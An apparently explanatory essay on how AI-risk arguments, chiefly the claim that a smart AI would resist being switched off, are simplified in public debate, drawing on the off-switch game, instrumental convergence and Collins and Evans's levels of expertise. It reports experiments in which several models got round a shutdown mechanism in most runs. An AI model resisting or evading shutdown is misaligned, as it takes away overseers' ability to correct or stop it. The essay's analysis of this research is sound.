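# How technical ideas about AI risk are simplified and repeated in public debate

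## The phrases, the theory behind them, and what counts as understanding

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI write long arguments, with definitions, conditions and sometimes theorems. Journalists, lawmakers and students mostly meet these ideas in much shorter forms, such as the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that turns the world into paperclips; "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe; and the news story about an AI model that blackmailed an engineer in a test. People who think the danger is overblown also use short forms, such as "stochastic parrot", a term that describes language models as stitching words together without understanding their meaning. Each of these is a compact phrase, which is a word, sentence, number or short story that stands for a longer technical argument and that people can repeat without it.

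Most ideas, in any field, spread this way. But people who repeat a phrase may know the argument behind it or only the words, and nobody can tell which without knowing the argument. So it helps to examine one phrase in full, such as "a smart enough AI will not let us switch it off". People usually say this in answer to "Can't we just switch it off?", which the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, an explainer from a campaign group, describes as a common rebuke. As early as 1951, in a radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

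### The argument behind the sentence

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) gave the modern version with a chess-playing robot. Nobody programs the robot to value its own survival. But a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The system has a goal that reaches some way into the future.
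2. It can foresee that someone may shut it down.
3. Shutdown would lower the chance of reaching the goal.
4. It can do something to prevent the shutdown.
5. Nothing in its training outweighs the incentive that the first four premises create.

If all five premises hold, the system will try to prevent the shutdown. Someone who says only "a smart enough AI will not let us switch it off" keeps this conclusion, reduces the second and fourth premises to the words "smart enough", and omits the other three. The omission matters because a system's reason to stay on comes from its goal, not from its intelligence alone.

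The first and third premises hold often but not always. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) claimed only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and "under a fairly wide range of conditions". Omohundro himself noted exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, though he thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

An agent can also have a reason to do something and still not do it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him pursue most of his ends, yet he is very unlikely to try to become one, since trying would take more sacrifice than he thinks the money is worth. Preventing a shutdown can also require sacrifices or carry risks. Gallow then models an agent whose desires are drawn at random from the space of all possible desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, but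 he does find biases towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later. The random draw is a big assumption, which Gallow grants to his opponents for the sake of argument. He says that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want.

Most of the serious disagreement is about the fifth premise. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model in which that premise fails. A robot is unsure what an action is worth to the human it serves. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce its plan and leave the human free to press the switch. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10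 = 2 on average. Announcing the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because a human who knows her own interests allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot does better by leaving her able to switch it off.

The result depends on the robot's doubt and on the human's good judgement. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch. If the human presses at random half the time, waiting in the first example is worth only 1, which is less than acting at once. Sometimes it is right for the machine not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. The model therefore shows that not every goal-directed machine has a built-in reason to resist being switched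 off, but not that anyone has built a machine with the right kind of doubt.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) offers another challenge to the same premise. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and survival may serve one goal without serving the whole set. A request to shut down also carries information. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. A machine that receives an urgent request to stop should likewise raise its estimate that continuing would end badly. And for the argument to support fears of a global catastrophe, the system must resist shutdown even when its own actions are leading to one, which would frustrate many goals besides ours.

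All of this shows that the argument is incomplete, not that its conclusion is false. Some people fear that training will produce systems indifferent to human wishes, and Thorstad wants them to defend exactly that case. A theorem by Krakovna and Kramar attempts a defence, but it assumes that training does not determine how a system behaves in situations it never met in training. Thorstad replies that current systems do apply what they learned to new situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He seems right, though he grants that models do this imperfectly.

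Experiments provide a little evidence. Thorstad reviews a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the experimenters said that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These results fit badly with "will not let us", because the rates change so much with the wording, and also with the idea that resistance never occurs unless someone programs it in. The task was harmless and the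 three models are all more than a year old, so the study provides little evidence either way about more capable systems.

The sceptic's phrase, "we can just switch it off", also leaves out several conditions. Someone must notice the problem in time, the system must not also be running somewhere else, and the people in charge must be willing to accept the losses from stopping it.

### The terms behind the argument

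*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) divides this into two problems. Outer alignment means specifying the right goal, which can be difficult. In a simple example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train a model to predict the next word when they want a helpful and accurate product, and the two aims only partly coincide. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to adopt the goal it was trained on. This can fail because developers select a system by its behaviour on the training data and cannot directly choose the goal that produces that behaviour. Suppose a robot learns to fetch coffee in a building where the coffee machine always stands beside a red door. It may have learned to find coffee or to find red doors,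 and its training record would look the same in both cases.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same subgoals, because those subgoals are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The shutdown argument applies the claim to self-preservation. Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the separate claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

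*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, usually means a less capable system, roughly one that matches people across most kinds of mental work. There is no agreed definition, so people who disagree about AGI may be talking about different systems. For a survey of AI researchers, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which some would already call superintelligence. Others care more about independence. Anthony Aguirre, for example, sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

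An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that could never end would be such a loss, even if everyone survived.

*Loss of control* is the loosest of these terms. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the phrase covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In the International AI Safety Report, it covers only systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and the 2026 edition narrowed this to cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) explains that a system that behaves unreliably but that its operators can easily correct fits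 the European definition but not the other. A policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could cause people to lose control even if no AI gained control of anything.

### Three things that can happen to an idea

When an argument shrinks to a phrase, critics tend to complain that people have "dumbed it down". The complaint runs together three different things.

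Simplification drops a claim's conditions but leaves it roughly true. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* campaign site that accompanies a book on superintelligence, compares subgoals to refuelling, because drivers have many destinations but almost everyone has to stop for petrol. The comparison leaves out the decision theory but keeps the word "almost", which the page later stresses.

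Distortion changes the claim. A summary at Human Progress, a site critical of the worry, presents instrumental convergence as the fear that intelligent machines will "inevitably" develop a drive to survive, and objects that this treats AI too much like an evolved organism. Bostrom's thesis does not include "inevitably", and he expressly denied that artificial agents must value survival for its own sake. The critic's further point, that designers can make an AI's goals conditional, is a fair challenge to the fifth premise. People who share the worry can distort it too. Omohundro opened with the condition "without special precautions", and a speaker who drops it turns a warning about careless design into a prediction about all intelligent machines. According to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers took the paperclip story to be about outer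 alignment, though its author says he meant inner alignment.

Shallow repetition describes a speaker who uses a compact phrase correctly in conversation but cannot explain, apply or qualify the argument it stands for. Omohundro and a dinner guest who heard the phrase last week can say the same words, but only the guest is repeating them shallowly. A phrase repeated shallowly can still be true. For example, most people who say that smoking causes lung cancer could not describe how it does. Conversely, a campaigner who fully understands a claim can distort it by deliberately leaving out its conditions.

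"A smart enough AI will not let us switch it off" is a rough simplification if the speaker means a capable system with a long-range goal and no effective safeguard. It becomes a distortion when meant as a prediction about any sufficiently intelligent system, because the argument is that a system would resist shutdown to pursue its goal, not simply because it is intelligent.

### Testing for understanding

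Four questions go a long way towards separating people who know an argument from people who know its slogan.

One test of understanding is whether people can explain the mechanism. For the shutdown sentence, they should be able to explain that survival is a means to some other end, rather than answer "Because it wants to live, like us." Bostrom worried that Omohundro's word "drive" invited this mistake, and observed that people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so. The standard need not be high. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew understood the chess argument and explained it to his friends.

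*Can they apply it to a new case?* Suppose that an AI program runs as identical copies on two servers, and an engineer is about to turn one server off. Someone who knows only the slogan will expect the program to resist, but someone who understands the argument will see that the other copy can still pursue the goal, so losing one may matter little. They will also see that the program has much more reason to resist an attempt to rewrite the goal in both copies. Gallow gives another useful case, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve itself would only delay the milk.

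Someone who understands instrumental convergence can tell it from similar ideas. It is easy to confuse with the orthogonality thesis, with malice and with a survival instinct. It is also easy to assume that if survival would be useful to a system, the system will pursue it. Gallow's billionaire example shows that this doesn't follow.

*Can they say what would make it false?* This is probably the hardest of the four questions, and both believers and sceptics can fail it. A believer might answer that the claim fails for a machine that is unsure of its goal and trusts the human's judgement, or that it would count heavily against the claim if capable systems reliably accepted shutdown under pressure. A sceptic who says "just switch it off" should be able to say what kind of test result would change his mind.

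A person can pass one test and fail another, and there is no record of the nephew's views on the fourth. Repeating a phrase doesn't mean that someone has failed any of the tests. Specialists use the same short forms with each other to save time, and a senator with thirty seconds to speak will use one however much she knows. A quotation in a newspaper or a hearing transcript therefore shows that a phrase has spread and whether its meaning has shifted, but finding out what the speaker understands requires asking more questions. Asking only whether people believe a claim doesn't establish whether they know the theory behind it. In Field's survey, 51% of the researchers agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, although most had at best heard of instrumental convergence.

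## Collins and Evans on levels of expertise

Most of the AI experts in Field's survey hardly knew one of the central arguments about AI's dangers. Words like "expert" and "layman" are too coarse to describe them. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans divide specialist knowledge into five levels, according to how people acquire it and what it lets them do.

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, asked in *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) how far people without credentials should take part in technical decisions. They accepted earlier studies showing that such people sometimes know things that official experts miss. After the Chernobyl accident, for instance, Cumbrian sheep farmers understood things about managing contaminated flocks that the certified scientists ignored. But some of Collins and Evans's colleagues seemed to set no limit on outsiders'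 participation, and defended vaccine scares on the ground that ordinary people have a folk wisdom equal to science. Collins says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that this "seemed crazy to me".

### The five levels

*Beer-mat knowledge* consists of facts that a person can recite, in a pub quiz for example, but cannot otherwise use. An online summary of the scheme, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, gives the example that knowing how the bishop moves does not make someone a chess player.

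*Popular understanding* comes from journalism and popular books. People at this level grasp what a field's ideas mean and can pass them on.

*Primary source knowledge* comes from reading a field's papers without contact with its practitioners. Collins (2016) writes in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that it takes fluency in the language, a general education up to university level, some understanding of libraries, and perseverance.

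*Interactional expertise* is fluency in the language of a specialist field, gained through long conversation with its members, without the ability to do the work. Someone at this level can follow a technical dispute and make sensible judgements about it. Collins acquired it from physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space caused by events such as colliding stars. He first interviewed them in 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he attended nearly all their conferences. He could talk physics with them over lunch but could not do a calculation or help build the apparatus. Managers of large scientific projects and reviewers of grant applications depend on the same skill, because they judge work they do not do themselves.

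*Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the specialist work and add to it. Newcomers acquire it by apprenticeship, as doctoral students do in a laboratory.

The main division between the levels is between reading papers and talking to the people who write them. It depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. Anyone who grows up in a society has enough of it to hold a conversation or understand a textbook. Beer-mat knowledge, popular understanding and primary source knowledge require only this general tacit knowledge, so even someone who has read every paper remains a well-informed outsider. Interactional and contributory expertise also require the tacit knowledge of the specialist group, which its members learn from one another.

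Collins (2016) gives an example in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational wave physics who had lost his credibility, published a paper linking his old claims of gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked scientists what they thought of the paper, he found that he was the only person who had read it. To an outsider it looked like a candidate for a Nobel Prize, and almost twenty years later it still passed the automatic screening of a physics preprint server.

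Even reading specialists' private messages may not be enough to judge what they say. In September 2015, when the gravitational-wave detectors registered their first real signal, Collins saved 104 emails from the first two days. He knew only about 20 of the 45 people who had written them, and he could not tell how seriously to take the others. People who follow arguments about AI risk on public forums without knowing the writers face the same difficulty.

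### Passing as a physicist

To show that interactional expertise is more than bluff, Collins and Evans adapted the imitation game, the parlour game on which Turing based his test of machine intelligence. A judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who only pretends to, and tries to tell which is which. In one series, blind people pretending to be sighted passed 86% of the time, while sighted people pretending to be blind passed 13% of the time. Blind people spend their lives talking with the sighted, but most sighted people spend little time talking to the blind.

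Collins also took the test. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. The rules banned mathematical questions, and the organisers edited out obvious quirks of style. Nine other physicists in the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought he was the physicist.

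This shows that the judges could not identify Collins, which is impressive, but some later accounts exaggerated the result. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported it correctly. The blog post *Scientific Expert or Not. Does it matter?* incorrectly reported that seven of the nine judges picked Collins. In *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, Collins (2018) wrote that he had done "better than the physicist", a claim based on two votes.

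In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins tried a more elaborate version. A physicist set eight new questions, such as which sources of noise a detector avoids by being underground and very cold. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers received all 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the highest possible total for each person was 32.

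| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The gravitational-wave physicists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the astronomers, who averaged only a little more than 2 points, the score for "unconvincing". The best of them had relied on seminars, papers seen on committees and articles like those in *Scientific American*.

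The last column matters most for how phrases spread. Social scientists with no special knowledge of the field gave everyone nearly the same mark, which suggests that a lay audience cannot tell a specialist from someone who has read a few articles. But only two people did the marking in that column, and Collins was testing his own theory on himself.

He also marked the answers, and one of his mistakes came from outdated knowledge. He believed that building a detector underground mainly protects it from changes in gravity caused by wind altering the density of the air, and he thought the physicists were wrong when they gave a different answer. He would have been right a decade earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground matter more. Interactional expertise goes out of date without regular contact with the field, presumably faster in AI, where the leading models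 change within months.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of an argument recorded in 2000 that shows what fluency involves better than any score does. Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, argued that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level that the planned 4-kilometre detectors needed, and that their extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", which was planned for the big detectors, and whether this might add noise of its own. Barish agreed that it might, but called this boring technical noise, not a fundamental obstacle. Collins had invited his readers to guess his question before they read on. Many who had followed every step until then will have failed, and he concludes that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand a science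 when they don't.

### Five statements about one idea

The levels are easier to see in a single case. Here are five invented remarks about instrumental convergence.

1. *Beer-mat knowledge:* "Instrumental convergence means that AIs with different goals would all try to stay switched on."
2. *Popular understanding:* "Whatever you want it to do, it can't do it when it's off, and it can do more of it with more money and more computers. So those things are useful for almost any goal."
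3. *Primary source knowledge:* "Bostrom claims this only for a fairly wide range of goals. The robot in the off-switch paper leaves the switch alone because it is unsure what the human wants, and Gallow gives an agent random desires and finds no general bias towards survival."
4. *Interactional expertise:* "The people I talk to don't worry much about random desires. They argue about what training does to a model's goals, and if you bring them a new shutdown result they want to see the exact instructions first."
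5. *Contributory expertise:* "I ran the shutdown test again and varied how much work was left. If the model is protecting its goal, it should resist more with nine problems to go than with one. If it has just misread its instructions, the number shouldn't matter."

The question "Why would a chess program care about being switched off?" distinguishes popular understanding from beer-mat knowledge. Someone who has read a decent popular book can give Omohundro's answer, while someone with beer-mat knowledge will repeat the one sentence they know.

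You can tell popular understanding from primary source knowledge by asking someone for a case in which a capable machine would let you switch it off, and for the assumptions behind that case. Someone who has read the papers can describe a robot that allows this because it is uncertain about what the person wants, and can explain the conditions the result depends on.

Someone who has only read the papers won't know which ones specialists still argue about and which they ignore, because nobody publishes a list of the ignored ones. Someone with interactional expertise will know, and will also know roughly what specialists say about Gallow in informal conversation.

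Collins and Evans propose, as a "bold conjecture", that a person with the greatest possible interactional expertise would be indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Conversation may therefore never separate interactional from contributory expertise. Telling them apart requires a practical test, such as giving the person a model and its records and asking why the model ignored an instruction.

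### Settled and disputed science

The online summary of the scheme describes popular understanding as "only appropriate to settled science". When specialists agree, a good article will largely match what a good specialist would say, so the reader loses detail but is not misled. When they disagree, the writer has to choose whose view to report, and the reader cannot tell how much weight other specialists give it.

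Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, give political examples of people understating and overstating how far experts agree. Thabo Mbeki, as president of South Africa, decided against distributing antiretroviral drugs and cited disputes he had found on the internet as proof that scientists were divided, when they were not. Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan often acted as if economists agreed with their policies, when economists did not. Collins and colleagues think politicians may reject expert advice but must not misstate how far the experts agree.

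The debate about AI risk includes both settled and disputed claims. Few specialists would deny that staying switched on is useful for many goals, but they disagree about whether training will produce systems that act on this. A reader who meets both claims in the same popular book is likely to hold them with equal confidence. A sceptical article has the same effect when it moves from well-established facts about how language models are trained to unsettled claims about what they can never understand. People who make Mbeki's mistake about AI risk say "the experts can't agree, so there's nothing in it", while those who make Thatcher's say "the experts all say we're doomed" or "no serious scientist believes this".

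Talking to specialists doesn't entirely solve the problem. Collins defines experts as people who have absorbed the ways of an expert group, whether or not the group is right. Two experts can therefore disagree fiercely and both remain experts, and there are experts in astrology. Someone who spends ten years among researchers who fear AI will learn which papers that group ignores, and would learn to name different papers after ten years among its critics. According to a 2008 review of the book in American Scientist, the scheme makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant but works less well when several are competing. This criticism applies strongly to AI risk, where machine-learning researchers, philosophers and social scientists all claim a say. Collins and colleagues have since proposed panels of practising experts and social scientists, nicknamed "the Owls", who would help to decide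 which fields are relevant and report how far they agree, though someone would still have to choose the panel members.

### Objections to the scheme

Nobody has to master one of the five levels before reaching the next. The physicists who ignored Weber's paper knew less about its contents than a diligent layman who had read it. Some people do excellent specialist work and explain it badly. Interactional expertise is also more a part of contributory expertise than a stage before it, since Collins holds that apprentices need the language to learn the craft.

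Collins and colleagues admit that they cannot say exactly where interactional expertise ends and contributory expertise begins. In literary criticism, for example, talking is most of the work, and peer reviewers contribute to a science by judging it. Collins and colleagues find the unclear boundary philosophically irritating but harmless in practice. It is harmless here too, because the evidence about public debate mostly concerns people who know a field from reading about it rather than from talking with its specialists.

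A physicist who reviewed the book for Physics World (*Spot the physicist*) thought the ban on mathematics made the imitation game too easy. He also argued that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the test, because general skill with data and instruments matters a lot. The 2015 scores partly answer this argument, because the astronomers did hardly better than the social scientists. But the scores measured how well people talk about a field, not how well they find errors in a paper. An AI researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence may still be the best person to find the flaw in a shutdown experiment.

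The other main complaint is about who counts as an interactional expert. Selinger and Mix (2004) object in *On interactional expertise* that the category gives activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators the same status. Other critics have wanted to widen the category, including Plaisance and Kennedy, who proposed in 2014 that it cover anyone who can interact "interestingly and productively" with specialists, partly to make technical decisions more democratic.

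Collins and Evans reply that a looser definition would produce "interactional expertise lite". They would ask how long a person has spent talking with the specialists, what kinds of question he would fail in an imitation game, and whether he can tell, without formal explanation, which publications the specialists find credible. They test definitions on the parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents had an enormous stake in the question and painful experience of it, but no deep contact with the researchers, so a definition that counts them as experts on vaccine safety is too loose. AIDS activists who learned to discuss drug trials with medical researchers do qualify.

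This answers Selinger and Mix fairly well, since it makes time and fluency the test and ignores job titles. But in the same paper Collins and Evans also stretch the idea to cover the ordinary understanding between men and women, and they concede that it is in danger of covering language as a whole.

### What to expect of journalists, lawmakers and students

From the start, Collins and Evans thought "high level journalists" might acquire interactional expertise. Zvi Reich (2012) qualifies this in *Journalism as Bipolar Interactional Expertise*, arguing that experienced reporters acquire it to different degrees because they have real conversations with their sources and largely imagined ones with their audiences. The imagined audience limits what they learn and gives them an incentive to prefer information that is quick to get and simple to convey. Commercial pressure and new ways of measuring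 audiences have strengthened that incentive.

If Collins and Evans are right, reporters who have covered AI for years should include the conditions an argument depends on more often than general reporters do, especially when a claim is disputed, and should less often mistake a marginal paper for an important one. If Reich is also right, a well-informed reporter with 600 words will still write "paperclip maximizer" without explaining it, so the two groups' articles will differ less than their knowledge does, and articles alone are not enough to judge what reporters know.

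Few lawmakers have ten years to spend with researchers. If Collins and Evans are right, most probably have only beer-mat knowledge or popular understanding, plus whatever their briefings add. They are likely to use the phrases correctly but stumble over follow-up questions, and to overestimate or underestimate how far specialists agree. The few who have dealt with the same researchers for years are likely to do better than colleagues who have only read a lot. If one good briefing closed that gap, Collins and Evans would be wrong about the need for long contact.

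Collins and Evans say that students in class learn science as classrooms teach it, which differs from the expertise of people doing research. If so, a student who has taken a course on AI safety can probably explain instrumental convergence and cite the papers, but probably doesn't know which papers researchers have stopped discussing. A doctoral student in a safety research group probably does know, even if she has read less. AI researchers who work on something else should resemble the astronomers, who were clever and came from the same department but gave unconvincing answers. Field's survey fits that prediction.

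The scheme is less useful for explaining why people are content to use words whose meaning they leave to others, a habit that the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the anthropologist Dan Sperber tried to account for. But the marks given by the uninformed social scientists suggest one reason why nobody stops them. If listeners cannot tell a specialist from someone who has learned only the phrases, that person will seldom lose a public argument for lack of deeper knowledge.

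## Why people use technical words they cannot explain

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He knew only that both are common trees that shed their leaves. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong if he had called a beech an elm. Since nothing in his head distinguished the two trees, something outside it had to determine which one his word referred to.

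### Leaving the meaning to experts

Putnam's explanation was a *division of linguistic labour*. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few know how to test whether a ring is gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but most don't need to know how to test for it because they can go to the testers when in doubt. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. He expected the rise of science to produce more of these words, as it had with "water", which had no experts before chemistry.

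By this standard, a senator who uses the term "inner alignment" with only a hazy idea of what it means has done nothing wrong. She is talking about inner alignment, much as Putnam was talking about elms, as long as she would accept correction from people who work on it. Putnam's account requires ordinary speakers and experts to cooperate in some organised way, and a speaker who would never ask an expert gets no benefit from what experts know.

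The senator relies on experts only for the meaning of a word, though people easily go further and treat the word as evidence. A goldsmith's test can show whether a ring is gold, but not whether gold is a good investment. Similarly, Bostrom can tell the senator what "instrumental convergence" refers to without settling whether trained systems will resist being switched off. Putnam's theory doesn't justify concluding that experts must have established that a danger exists because they have a name for it.

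Leaving a word's meaning to experts works for "gold" because the people who test gold agree. The European Union and the International AI Safety Report define "loss of control" differently, so a speaker who defers to experts on that term would get different answers from the two groups. Putnam does not explain how she should choose between them, and she may choose the experts she already likes. If she has never noticed the difference, there may be no fact about which of the two things she meant. "AGI" has the same problem, and "p(doom)" has a worse one, since nobody has the job of deciding which catastrophes count. Deference is therefore a fairly good explanation for the use of "inner alignment" but a rather poor one for the use of "AGI".

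Some philosophers also object that Putnam gives scientists too much authority over other people's words. The objection applies to sceptics' phrases too, such as "stochastic parrot", which depends on the everyday word "understand". Computer scientists have no test for understanding that everyone else must accept.

An interviewer could find out whether people defer to specialists on a term's meaning by telling them that specialists use it differently from how they do. People who defer will accept the correction, while those who have formed their own meaning will argue. If specialists disagree about the term, the person being interviewed ought to ask which specialists the interviewer means.

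### Believing what one half understands

People also sincerely repeat whole claims that they cannot explain. *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (Sperber, 1997) explains this by distinguishing two ways of believing something. People treat an intuitive belief as fact and reason from it without thinking about where it came from. They hold a reflective belief inside another belief that gives a reason to accept it, such as "the teacher said so" or "scientists have proved it".

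He gives an example in a chapter of *The Concept of Authority* (2007), edited by Pasquino and Harris. A teacher tells little Lucy that cucumbers are 95% water. Lucy thinks of water as a liquid, and cucumbers are solid, so she cannot see how this could be true. But she trusts the teacher, so she believes that cucumbers are *somehow* 95% water. She may work out how in time. Her parents have also told her that God is everywhere, and she can believe this in the same way, though she will probably never fully work it out.

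Sperber argues that the mind needs something like quotation marks for ideas it only half understands. A person has a limited stock of concepts, so when she meets a new one, she has to keep the word as a placeholder until she grasps it. Reasoning freely from a half-understood claim would also be risky, because she could contradict herself without noticing. She therefore treats the claim with caution and, according to his blog post *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, believes it mainly because of the authority of its source.

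This fits shallow repetition closely. Someone who holds "a smart enough AI will not let us switch it off" in Lucy's way will agree with it and repeat it correctly, but she will not apply it to a new case, such as the program running on two servers. The theory may also explain why people can say that AI might end humanity and still pay into a pension. But smokers ignore a danger they understand well, so shallow understanding may not be the reason.

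People can repeat a claim without even believing it. In the same collection, the philosopher Gloria Origgi writes that people entertain many half-formed ideas just to keep a conversation going, and that some are worth repeating unchecked for their effect on listeners. She retells Jerzy Kosinski's novel *Being There*, in which a simple-minded gardener, talking about plants, tells the President of the United States that growth has its seasons. The President takes this as a remark about the economy and quotes it on television the next day. Anyone who then deferred to the President would have been relying on a gardener who knew no economics.

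Some phrases impress people because they are hard to understand. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber notes that readers often judge a text profound when they have failed to grasp it. Listeners assume that what someone tells them is worth working out, though they give up on an obscure sentence if it comes from nobody in particular. If it comes from an author they admire, they expect the extra effort to bring an extra reward, and they may take the difficulty itself as a sign of depth without ever arriving at a meaning. The reasoning becomes circular when they then admire the author more for this apparent depth, and across a whole population the admiration can keep growing unchecked.

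Most of Sperber's examples come from philosophers such as Heidegger and Derrida, but one is about machines. In *The Emperor's New Mind*, the physicist Roger Penrose drew on black holes, quasicrystals and the structure of the brain to argue that no machine could ever reproduce some aspects of human thought. Sperber doubts that most readers could judge the argument. Because it came from Penrose, they took its difficulty as a sign that it would survive expert scrutiny. A newcomer to AI safety may well react in the same way to "mesa-optimizer", the specialists' word for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. This effect cannot explain the success of the paperclip maximizer, because that idea is easy to picture.

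*How Gullible Are We* (Mercier, 2017) reviews the psychological evidence and rejects the long-held view that people are strongly gullible. People check a message against what they already believe, and they trust a source more if it seems competent and well-meaning. *Epistemic Vigilance*, which Mercier co-wrote with Sperber, Clément and others, similarly argues that people have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed.

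These checks work less well when the listener knows little about the subject. Competence is hard to judge, as the uninformed markers in Collins's 2015 test found, and judging plausibility may favour one side. Everybody has switched off a machine, so "we can just switch it off" sounds right at once, while the claim that a machine might prevent it sounds like science fiction. The sceptic's phrase should therefore spread more easily among people who have thought about neither claim, unless someone they trust tells them otherwise.

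An experimenter could attribute the same sentence about AI to a trusted source for half the participants and to a distrusted one for the rest. The source should matter much more to people who cannot explain the sentence than to people who can. If it matters equally to both groups, trust has an effect, but that effect has little to do with half-understanding.

### Simplification inside science

In a 1935 book about how a blood test for syphilis became an accepted fact, the Polish physician and microbiologist Ludwik Fleck described each science as having an inner circle of specialists and an outer circle of educated amateurs. In his account, the same person belongs to the inner circle of one or two fields and the outer circle of many others. Even specialists get most of their knowledge from popular science, including many of the comparisons they think with.

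In Fleck's account, a finding changes as it moves from specialists to the public. In a journal article it is tentative and personal, and the author states reservations about it. In a handbook it becomes an impersonal statement that the field accepts. A popular account then leaves out the disputes and adds a vivid picture, which makes the finding look simple and certain. Popular accounts also influence specialists, who want their own work to look as clear and certain.

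The study of shutdown resistance by Schlatter and colleagues illustrates how a simplified claim could make its way back to specialists. The study's results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. A policy summary might reduce them to "leading models resisted shutdown", and a headline to "AI refuses to be turned off". A researcher in another branch of AI who reads only the headline is not a specialist on this question, however distinguished in their own field. They may then repeat the headline's version in the first line of a grant application, where specialists will read it.

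If Fleck's sequence holds for AI, a result should be stated with fewer conditions and more confidence as it moves from paper to handbook to newspaper. But much of the argument about AI risk first appeared in books, blog posts and open forums, where specialists and amateurs both read it, and a newspaper may have restored a doubt that the blog post lacked. *Discourse Studies of Scientific Popularization* (2003) criticises the idea of one-way simplification for a public that is a "blank slate".

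The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner went further than Fleck in 1990. According to the blog summary *Hilgartner. (1990) The dominant view of popularization* (2008), he opposed a two-stage picture in which scientists first produce genuine knowledge and popularizers then spread a degraded copy. He found no criterion that reliably separated the two. Using the place of publication requires deciding which of the many meetings, reports and committees where scientists speak count as scientific. Precision is a matter of degree. Originality doesn't work either, because even a single paper contains differently worded statements and summaries of the same finding.

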